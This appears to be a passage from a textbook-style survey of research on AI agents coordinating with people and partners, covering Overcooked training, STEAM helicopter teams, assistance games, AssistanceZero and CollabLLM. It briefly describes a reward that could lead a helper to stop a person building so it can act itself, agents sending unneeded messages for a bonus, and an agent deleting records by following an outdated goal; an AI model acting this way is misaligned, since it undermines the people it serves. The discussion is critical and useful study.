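Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a varied set of partners and needs no list of symmetries. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) first trained 32 Overcooked agents separately by self-play, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. Saving untrained, half-trained and fully trained copies of each agent gave 96 partners of varied skill. The researchers then trained a new agent to do as well as possible with all of them. The partners were frozen, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

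The range of skill among the training partners mattered most. When paired with a stand-in that imitated human players, the agent trained with partners of varied skill delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when trained only with fully trained partners. With partners that moved at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Varying the partners' network designs as well brought no further improvement.

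In a study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play agents scored significantly higher than agents from self-play, population training, or training with a model that imitated human players. People also strongly preferred them as partners. Their training needed no recordings of people, though each new kitchen required a new set of training partners.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, vary the task instead. Let $S(\pi_p, \pi_C, m)$ be the expected score of an agent $\pi_C$ with partner $\pi_p$ in kitchen $m$. Fictitious Co-Play averages over a set of partners $P$ in one kitchen, while Cross-Environment Cooperation averages over a set of kitchens $M$ with one partner, a copy of the agent:

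$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i \sim P}\,[S(\pi_i, \pi_C, m)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{m_i \sim M}\,[S(\pi_C, \pi_C, m_i)].$$

Their program can generate about $10^{17}$ kitchens, and they kept the five original ones out of training. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play agents, which had trained in a single kitchen, scored zero. So did agents trained in a single kitchen with E3T, a method that makes the training partner act partly at random and has the agent predict its partner's moves.

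The researchers then had 80 people play in two of the original kitchens. The Cross-Environment agents scored significantly higher than the Fictitious Co-Play agents, which had trained in the test kitchen. E3T, which had also trained there, scored highest. But people rated the Cross-Environment agents as more enjoyable and less frustrating partners than E3T, and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents make way for people even when doing so loses them points. People also rated the Cross-Environment agents the most adaptable and the most consistent, so an agent can adapt without seeming erratic.

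The results suggest that training in varied kitchens helps an agent work with new partners as well as in new kitchens, while training with varied partners isn't enough to prepare it for a new kitchen. But varied environments don't always prepare an agent for new partners. Jha and colleagues also used a simple game in which two agents must go to opposite squares. With unfamiliar partners, the Cross-Environment agents earned 0.93 of the maximum reward when only one pair of squares counted, but 0.40 when either of two pairs did. Fictitious Co-Play did worse, at 0.25. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with their two equally good meeting places.

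Training an agent with both varied partners and varied kitchens can make learning harder. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's unpredictable partner to the changing kitchens, the average score in the five original kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They think the combination needs larger networks and longer training. Zhang and colleagues later trained a successful agent with varied partners and kitchens, so the difficulty can be overcome.

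### Changing the arrangement instead of the agent

A designer can also change the conditions the agents work under, rather than the agents themselves. Klein and colleagues point out that bureaucracies with high staff turnover use set procedures in place of the familiarity that long-standing colleagues have. Fixed roles serve the same purpose. They suit a kitchen where the partners have similar skills, but as the soup calculation showed, they waste the skills of anyone who is better at the other job.

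Shared records can replace some conversation, as the shared store did for the GPT-6 Astra agents, but they don't necessarily show who has read them. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, someone entered a critical event on a shared display. The commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to check. A record in which each reader acknowledges important entries would have made the call unnecessary.

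Klein and colleagues describe policies that limit a system's actions without changing its code or needing its cooperation. A block on maintenance during Priya's sale would be one example.

Yadav and colleagues compared three changes of this kind in their experiment with free information:

- The protocol added three rules to the instructions: request everything you need, send what others request, and submit each task as soon as you can.
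- The payment was the $1,000 bonus for each piece of information sent.
- The visibility change hid the other agents' revenues and the public system messages. It also deleted each agent's record of its own private thoughts.

The table gives the average number of tasks completed, where the ceiling was 204.

| Model | No change | Protocol | Payment | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
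| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

The three-sentence protocol raised the average for all eight models. Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help models that lack skill, while payments help those that are unwilling to share. The results in the table fit this only loosely. In relative terms, the protocol helped GPT-5 mini and o3 most, and the researchers had classed both as unwilling. With the protocol, o3's response rate fell slightly, from 60.1% to 56.5%, while the share of ready tasks it submitted rose from 44.6% to 73.3%, so the rules apparently helped it get its own work done.

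The comparison program that set the ceiling followed essentially the same three rules, but no model that received them in writing exceeded 166. It is safer to have software carry out a step that is simple and always right than to ask a language model to do it. For example, o3 did far better once software handled the replies.

Rewards can encourage the wrong behaviour. With the bonus, some agents began sending information nobody had requested. This did no harm because the environment ignored duplicates, but rewarding each message in a workplace might produce many unnecessary ones.

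The visibility results are the hardest to interpret. Yadav and colleagues suggest that hiding revenues made some models less competitive and deprived Claude Sonnet 4 of useful signals. But Sonnet's results varied so much between runs that its decline may be due to chance. The change also removed three things at once, so the agents had less to read. The shorter input might by itself have helped a weak model such as GPT-4.1 mini.

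### Training a language model to ask

Developers commonly train language models on ratings of single replies. This encourages a model to answer a vague request straight away, even if a question would save the user several rounds of corrections. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for how well the rest of the conversation goes:

1. The model writes a reply to the conversation so far.
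2. Another language model plays a user with a particular goal, such as an article it wants written, and the two continue for a few turns.
3. A program scores the whole conversation. It adds a measure of success at the task to a language model's rating of how engaging the exchange was, and subtracts a penalty for length.
4. Training makes replies that lead to higher scores more likely.

If $m_j$ is the reply, $t^h_j$ the conversation up to that point, $t^f_j$ a possible continuation and $g$ the user's goal, the reward is

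$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j \mid t^h_j, g) = \mathbb{E}_{t^f_j}\big[R^*(t^h_j \cup \{m_j\} \cup t^f_j \mid g)\big],$$

where $R^*$ is the score from step 3. The simulated user has the goal in its instructions, but the model has to find it out. Asking about it pays only if the answer improves what follows.

Wu and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which reached the right answer in 11% of conversations about difficult maths problems. Instructions to ask clarifying questions raised this to 12.5%, although the model then sometimes asked unnecessary ones. The best version of the training raised it to 16.5% and shortened the conversations. On average across maths, coding and document editing, the trained models did 18.5% better than the best untrained version, but that is a relative gain on low scores.

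The reported 46% gain in "interactivity" is weaker evidence. A language model judged interactivity in the test, and training had rewarded the model based on a similar judgment, so the gain mainly confirms that the training worked as intended. In a more informative study of 201 crowd workers, those who wrote documents with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used ordinary models.

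### Beyond the cases the designers thought of

The reasons to design for behaviour are mostly practical. A hospital could require in a contract that a robot report any fault within ten seconds. A tester can measure the reporting time, an auditor can check it in the logs a year later, and both can repeat the check when the supplier replaces the model. They don't need access to the neural network or an agreed theory of understanding.

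Designers can specify and test only what they have thought of, which limits this approach. The three-rule protocol works because every task at the imaginary company is worth the same. If one report suddenly became urgent, agents that followed only those rules would still submit tasks in the order they became ready. Klein and colleagues themselves warn that explicit procedures are unlikely to be enough. CollabLLM has a similar limit because its simulated users do only what a language model playing a user would do.

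Defenders of the approach can reply that nobody has to foresee each situation if a program generates billions of them. An agent that copes with so many may have had to develop models of the goal and of its partner. Jha and colleagues think something like this happened. In their view, an agent trained in one kitchen learns movements, such as going to the third square from the left, while an agent trained in many kitchens learns that it has to cook onions and deliver them.

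They infer this from the agents' behaviour, without examining the agents' internal states. They found that agents without memory failed to learn in the varied environments, which fits the idea that an agent uses the start of a game to work out what it is dealing with. Other researchers used probes on similar agents and could read a partner's speed or skill, which also gives the reply some support about partner models.

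The support is much weaker for goal models, because the reward in all $10^{17}$ kitchens is for making the same onion soup. Designers could also vary the recipe and the guests, but they would first have to realise that these might change. If they generate situations automatically, they therefore need to list only what can vary instead of every case, but this shorter list can still omit something, such as the position of the coin in CoinRun.

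## How can a partner be designed to represent the shared goal?

Agents that only make onion soup gain little from representing the goal, even if they train in many kitchens. A designer who wants a partner to track the goal can write it into the program, have the system infer it from the person's actions, or teach a language model the reasons behind its instructions.

### Writing the goal into the program

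In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) worked out what agents would have to represent to act as a team. They contrast ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by following signs and rules, but only the drivers in a convoy have decided to do something together. If a driver in a convoy hears that the road ahead is closed, he should tell the others, whereas in ordinary traffic he could just turn off.

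Cohen and Levesque's notion of a joint persistent goal includes this duty. A team has a joint persistent goal to achieve $p$ if:

1. the members mutually believe that $p$ isn't true yet;
2. they mutually know that they all want $p$ to become true;
3. they mutually believe that each of them will keep $p$ as a "weak goal" until they all know that $p$ is achieved, impossible or irrelevant.

Mutual belief means that everyone believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on. A member has $p$ as a weak goal if she believes that $p$ is still false and wants it to become true, or if she has found out privately that $p$ is achieved, impossible or irrelevant and is committed to making this mutually believed. In the second case, she can stop working on the goal, but she has to tell her partners before she leaves.

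The definition also includes a condition $q$ that makes the goal worth pursuing. In the kitchen, $p$ might be that the soup is on the table and $q$ that the guest is coming. If the guest calls the system to cancel, it has to tell the person as well as stop preparing the soup.

This duty applies only when the joint goal ends. The simulated drone's software pilot could take a slower route while the team's goal remained achievable, so a joint persistent goal wouldn't require it to mention the delay. SharedPlans, a theory Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus published in revised form in 1996, can explain why the pilot should mention it. The theory uses an attitude called "intending that", an intention about what a partner or the whole group does. In a full SharedPlan, the members mutually believe that each intends that the group do the task, and they agree on the steps. Someone has a plan for each step.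 The others believe that this person can do it and intend that she succeed, but they don't need to know how she will do it.

Teams usually have only a partial SharedPlan, with some steps or assignments undecided. The SharedPlans theory has the features that Bratman's account of shared activity requires. Under it, the pilot would have a reason to report the delay if he intends that the camera operator get her photograph and believes that she needs the new arrival time. The pilot would have to work this out from how the two jobs depend on each other, which takes more reasoning than following a fixed duty to report.

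### Helicopters that waited forever

In *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), Tambe tested these ideas on simulated helicopter pilots in military exercises. He had first given the pilots fixed coordination rules, such as requiring scouts to report back after looking over the battle position. The rules worked for two or three pilots on simple missions, but larger teams failed in ways he hadn't foreseen. In one case, the only scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its message. In another, the commander ended an engagement and flew home, leaving the others at the battle position. Tambe could add a rule after each failure, but he couldn't anticipate the next one.

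He therefore built STEAM, a program based on joint persistent goals, with some ideas from SharedPlans. STEAM represents team activities, such as engaging the enemy, separately from what each pilot does. The leader proposes an activity and the others confirm it before anyone starts. A pilot that discovers a reason to end the activity has to make sure the team knows. STEAM also represents the roles an activity needs. If the only scout crashes, the others can infer that waiting for its report is pointless. They look for another pilot that can scout and, if there isn't one, return home together.

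Tambe reports that STEAM addressed all nine failures he had listed from the earlier system. STEAM teams took part in about ten exercises, and expert human pilots assessed them favourably. Tambe also reused all 283 STEAM rules for a transport mission without writing any new coordination rules. In simulated football he could use only 110 of them at first, partly because the players often failed to notice when a teammate's pass had gone wrong. Players need to track the team's progress as well as have the right team goal.

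The explicit goals also made STEAM easier to change. When experts wanted the helicopters to avoid enemy vehicles on their route, Tambe added the evasive manoeuvres and one condition under which the current flight plan counted as impossible. The existing rules then made whichever pilot saw a vehicle tell the others. He didn't run a controlled comparison between STEAM and fixed rules maintained by programmers, so the amount of work STEAM saved is his estimate.

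Reporting everything would be expensive, so a STEAM pilot sends a message only if

$$\tau C_{mt} > C_c.$$

Here $\tau$ is the probability that the others don't already know, $C_{mt}$ is the cost of the confusion if they don't, and $C_c$ is the cost of the message. Suppose $\tau$ is 10% and $C_c$ is 2. A pilot should report an enemy tank if $C_{mt}$ is 50, because the expected loss from staying silent is 5, but shouldn't report a landmark if $C_{mt}$ is 5, because the expected loss is only 0.5. STEAM used rough values such as "low" and "high".

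Tambe compared this policy with a "cautious" team that always communicated and a "reckless" one that rarely did. The cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. In the attack mission, the reckless team got stuck before it reached the battle position. In the transport mission, it succeeded with one or two messages when events went as expected, but failed when Tambe changed the scenario so that the transport helicopters arrived late.

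STEAM's designer still has to write down each team activity and the conditions that end it. The program also doesn't negotiate, so a pilot that disagrees has to follow the leader. Language models could make some of this work easier. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, note that connecting today's agents to each other doesn't establish who is responsible for what, or which commitments they share. They propose using a language model to suggest what a partner believes or wants, and storing each suggestion in a separate, explicit record with its evidence and uncertainty. This is a research proposal, and they recommend testing whether such records help agents recover from misunderstandings with different partners over time.

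### Working out what the person wants

STEAM's designer knew the goals in advance, but often only the person knows what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this situation as a game between a person and a helper, now usually called an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set of states $S$, and sets of actions $A^H$ for the person and $A^R$ for the helper;
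- the probability $P(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ that their actions lead from state $s$ to state $s'$;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible goals, and a probability distribution over the starting state and the true goal $\theta$;
- a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ that both players receive;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Only the person knows $\theta$ at the start. The helper's policy $\pi_R$ can depend on everything that has happened so far, but not directly on $\theta$. Together with the person's policy $\pi_H$, it should maximise

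$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right].$$

The helper's reward depends on a goal it can't see, so it can benefit from watching the person or asking questions. Suppose the person is making either tomato soup or onion soup, and the helper considers them equally likely. The person opens a tin of tomatoes. The helper's partner model estimates that people do this 80% of the time when they want tomato soup and 20% of the time when they want onion soup. Bayes' rule gives

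$$P(\text{tomato} \mid \text{tin}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8.$$

Now suppose that starting the right soup earns 10 points, starting the wrong one loses 10, and asking loses 2 because it interrupts the person. If the helper starts tomato soup, it can expect $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 6$ points. If it asks and the person answers correctly, it gets 8, so it should ask. It should act without asking only if it is more than 90% sure.

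A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the probability to 94% and the value of acting to 8.8. If the clue pointed to onion soup instead, the probability would return to 50% and the helper should ask. Waiting for this clue has an average value of about 8.6, so it is better than asking immediately if the delay subtracts less than about 0.6 points.

The person can help by choosing actions that reveal the goal. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) gives the person's incentive to do this as the reason assistance games originally had "cooperative" in their name. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that what is best for a person to do when working alone isn't generally best in such a game. In a cooking example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person signals which recipe she wants by waiting.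 Waiting would waste time if she were alone, but picking up an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot.

Signals like this work only if the helper interprets them correctly. Suppose the helper assumes that the person is deliberately signalling, so that she would open the tin 95% of the time for tomato soup and 5% of the time for onion soup. After the first clue, the helper is 95% sure the soup is tomato and starts cooking. If she was just behaving normally, the true probability is still 80%. The helper has reasoned correctly from a wrong model of her, and has given up an option worth 8 points for one worth 6.

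### A helper that builds houses

Early assistance games typically had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The person has to build a house from a transparent blueprint that the helper can't see. Both earn a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose one for each mistake.

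PPO, a standard training method, mostly failed because the helper's blocks tended to be wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the helper only for blocks it placed itself, which helped slightly. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the helper might stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

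The AssistanceZero method trains a network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. During training, the helper uses these predictions to search through possible actions and their results, much as AlphaZero does in chess or Go. The helper practises with a simulated person that combines imitation of real players with planning, because simulated builders based on imitation alone were too slow.

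The researchers compared this helper with two others. One learned to predict a builder's actions without seeing the blueprint, and would act only when confident in its prediction. The other started from the same training and then learned to imitate an expert human helper. The averages with the simulated person were:

| Helper | House completed | Person's placements and removals | Share built by helper |
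|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high. When the person removed one block, it removed the others at that height.

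The imitator had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practise extensively with the simulated person, so comparing the two doesn't show how much of the gain came from modelling the goal. Comparing AssistanceZero with PPO is more informative, because both trained in the same game with the same simulated person. The person needed 200 actions alone, 191 with the best PPO helper and 158 with AssistanceZero. Predicting the goal separately and planning with that prediction apparently made the task much easier to learn.

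However, the trained AssistanceZero helper did just as well when the researchers turned off the search and let the network choose actions directly. Predicting the house explicitly was useful in training, but the finished helper didn't need to plan with that prediction. The network may still have used information about the house internally. To find out, researchers would have to change that information and see whether the helper built something different.

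An assistance game also limits the helper to the goals its designer included. Every goal in $\Theta$ was a house, so this helper could not represent that the person wanted a garden or preferred to build alone. A helper that considers only tomato and onion soup will likewise interpret every clue as evidence for one or the other, and may become confident in a goal nobody has. Mirsky and colleagues argue that an agent needs to recognise when its representation can't express what a person is trying to teach it.

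### Teaching the reasons

A language model can represent a much wider range of goals, and people can explain to it why a goal matters, which helps it judge when an instruction applies. If the instruction is just "no onions", the model might not know whether this rules out a stock cube that contains onion, or whether it still applies if a guest cancels. If it knows that onions make this guest ill, it can work out that the stock cube should be left out too, and that onions are fine if she isn't coming.

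Some developers hope to get the same benefit by including reasons in training. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that explains many of its instructions. The company believes that a model can exercise good judgment in unfamiliar situations only if it understands why it should behave in a certain way.

Anthropic's argument is plausible, but testing it requires separating the effect of the reasons from the effect of more training. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same instructions and examples of good behaviour, then give one copy the true reasons and the other an equal amount of irrelevant text. The tests should include cases where the reason applies beyond the instruction's wording and cases where the reason no longer applies. A copy that had only become more cautious might reject the stock cube, but it would also refuse to use onions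 after the guest cancelled.

The test should check what the copies do as well as whether they can repeat the reason. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models often failed to apply concepts they had defined correctly, and the copies could similarly repeat a reason but fail to apply it.

An agent also needs the reasons behind the job it is doing, and these often go unrecorded. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) studied a small scientific team that used AI agents to write analysis code. When team members handed work over, they often passed on what the agent had produced but not why. The team partly solved this with "question loops", in which the agent asked them one question at a time before starting. Three people gave three different answers to one question, and hadn't realised they disagreed. But much of the discussion that resolved such disagreements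 never reached the agent's files.

Giving an agent more background doesn't necessarily help, though. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which files describing a project's context made agents more expensive to run without generally improving their success.

### When does modelling beliefs about goals help?

Telling a person what goal their partner has inferred might help, because they could correct a mistake early. Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025), in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, tested this in a simple game. The person walked to one of four stations, and an AI "fetcher" had to infer which one from their movements and bring the right tool. One group could always see which stations the fetcher still considered possible, a second could see this by pressing a button, and a third couldn't see it.

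Among the 279 people in the analysis, the groups needed similar numbers of steps (p = 0.965) and amounts of time (p = 0.928), and their satisfaction scores didn't differ significantly (p = 0.11). The paper's claim that sharing beliefs improved people's perception of the collaboration is based on their written comments. Of those who always saw the fetcher's beliefs, 49% described deliberate attempts to influence it, while 36% of those who never saw them said they were confused by its behaviour. This evidence is weaker than the scores because ChatGPT identified the themes in the comments and one of the researchers checked them.

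The fetcher inferred the goal in all three groups, so the experiment tested whether displaying the inference helps, not whether making it does. The display may have added little because people could already watch the fetcher move. Across the groups, 65% of people noticed that it was responding to their direction.

People also form beliefs about what their AI partner is trying to do, and an agent can take these into account. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) describes a person and an agent who need both a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire, with the person nearer the hydrant. An agent that expects the person to take the nearest tool will go the long way round to the extinguisher. An agent that expects the person to notice where it is going can head for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to the person, which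 is faster in this layout.

In the experiments, a person and an agent scored by reaching matching symbols on a grid without colliding. Yu and colleagues trained one agent with a simulated person who ignored its intentions, and another with a simulated person who tried to infer them. They then tested both agents with both kinds of simulated person:

| Simulated person | Agent trained with a person who ignores intentions | Agent trained with a person who infers intentions |
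|---|---|---|
| Ignores the agent's intentions | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Infers the agent's intentions | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Each kind of simulated person scored higher with the agent that had trained with that kind. So preparing an agent for a partner who infers intentions lowers the score if the actual partner doesn't. When 400 real people were divided among five kinds of agent, the agent prepared for a partner who infers intentions scored significantly higher than all the others.

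This is good evidence that accounting for people's beliefs can help in a game where the partners have to choose matching goals and can't talk. But the real people weren't very good at inferring intentions. In a separate experiment, they identified an ordinary agent's goal only 55% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose when the researchers trained the agent to make its goal easier to recognise. The successful agent may have done well partly because it had also learned to move in ways people could read. If so, we can't tell from the scores whether it stored anything about what its partner believed.

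### Goals that go out of date

A system's representation of a shared goal may become outdated. Lindley and colleagues describe this problem in a shared collection of files that they used for their own work with AI agents. They wrote down their goals so that agents could consult them first, but the written goals often stayed the same while people's ideas kept changing in meetings and conversations. The collection also contained transcripts of 186 meetings, which might have included the newer intentions, but it was hard to know which files an agent was relying on.

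Partners can also interpret the same current goal differently. In a machine-learning team that Lindley and colleagues studied, members thought they had the same goal but differed slightly on priorities and what counted as success. They often noticed these differences only at the next meeting. Agents made the problem worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow, with no way to check it against a shared understanding of the goal.

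These are small qualitative studies, one of them about the researchers' own team. They illustrate how the problem arises but don't measure how common or serious it is. Lindley and colleagues suggest showing whether a goal is current, who accepts it and why the team chose it. They also suggest having the system prompt people to review the goal when acting on an outdated version would be hard to undo or would affect others. They haven't tested these remedies.

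STEAM deals with part of this problem by requiring any pilot that learns a joint goal is over to tell the rest. But someone first has to recognise that the change matters. When the shop's owner decides on Thursday that half the customers must stay in the old system, Priya may treat this as a detail and leave "move all the customer records by Friday" in the agent's goal file. An agent that faithfully represents this goal will also move the records of the customers who were supposed to stay.

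The same calculation about whether to ask or act applies here, as long as the agent allows that its written goal may be out of date. Copying the records is easy to reverse, so the agent can reasonably go ahead without checking. Before it deletes the originals, it should ask Priya whether all the customers are still supposed to move.
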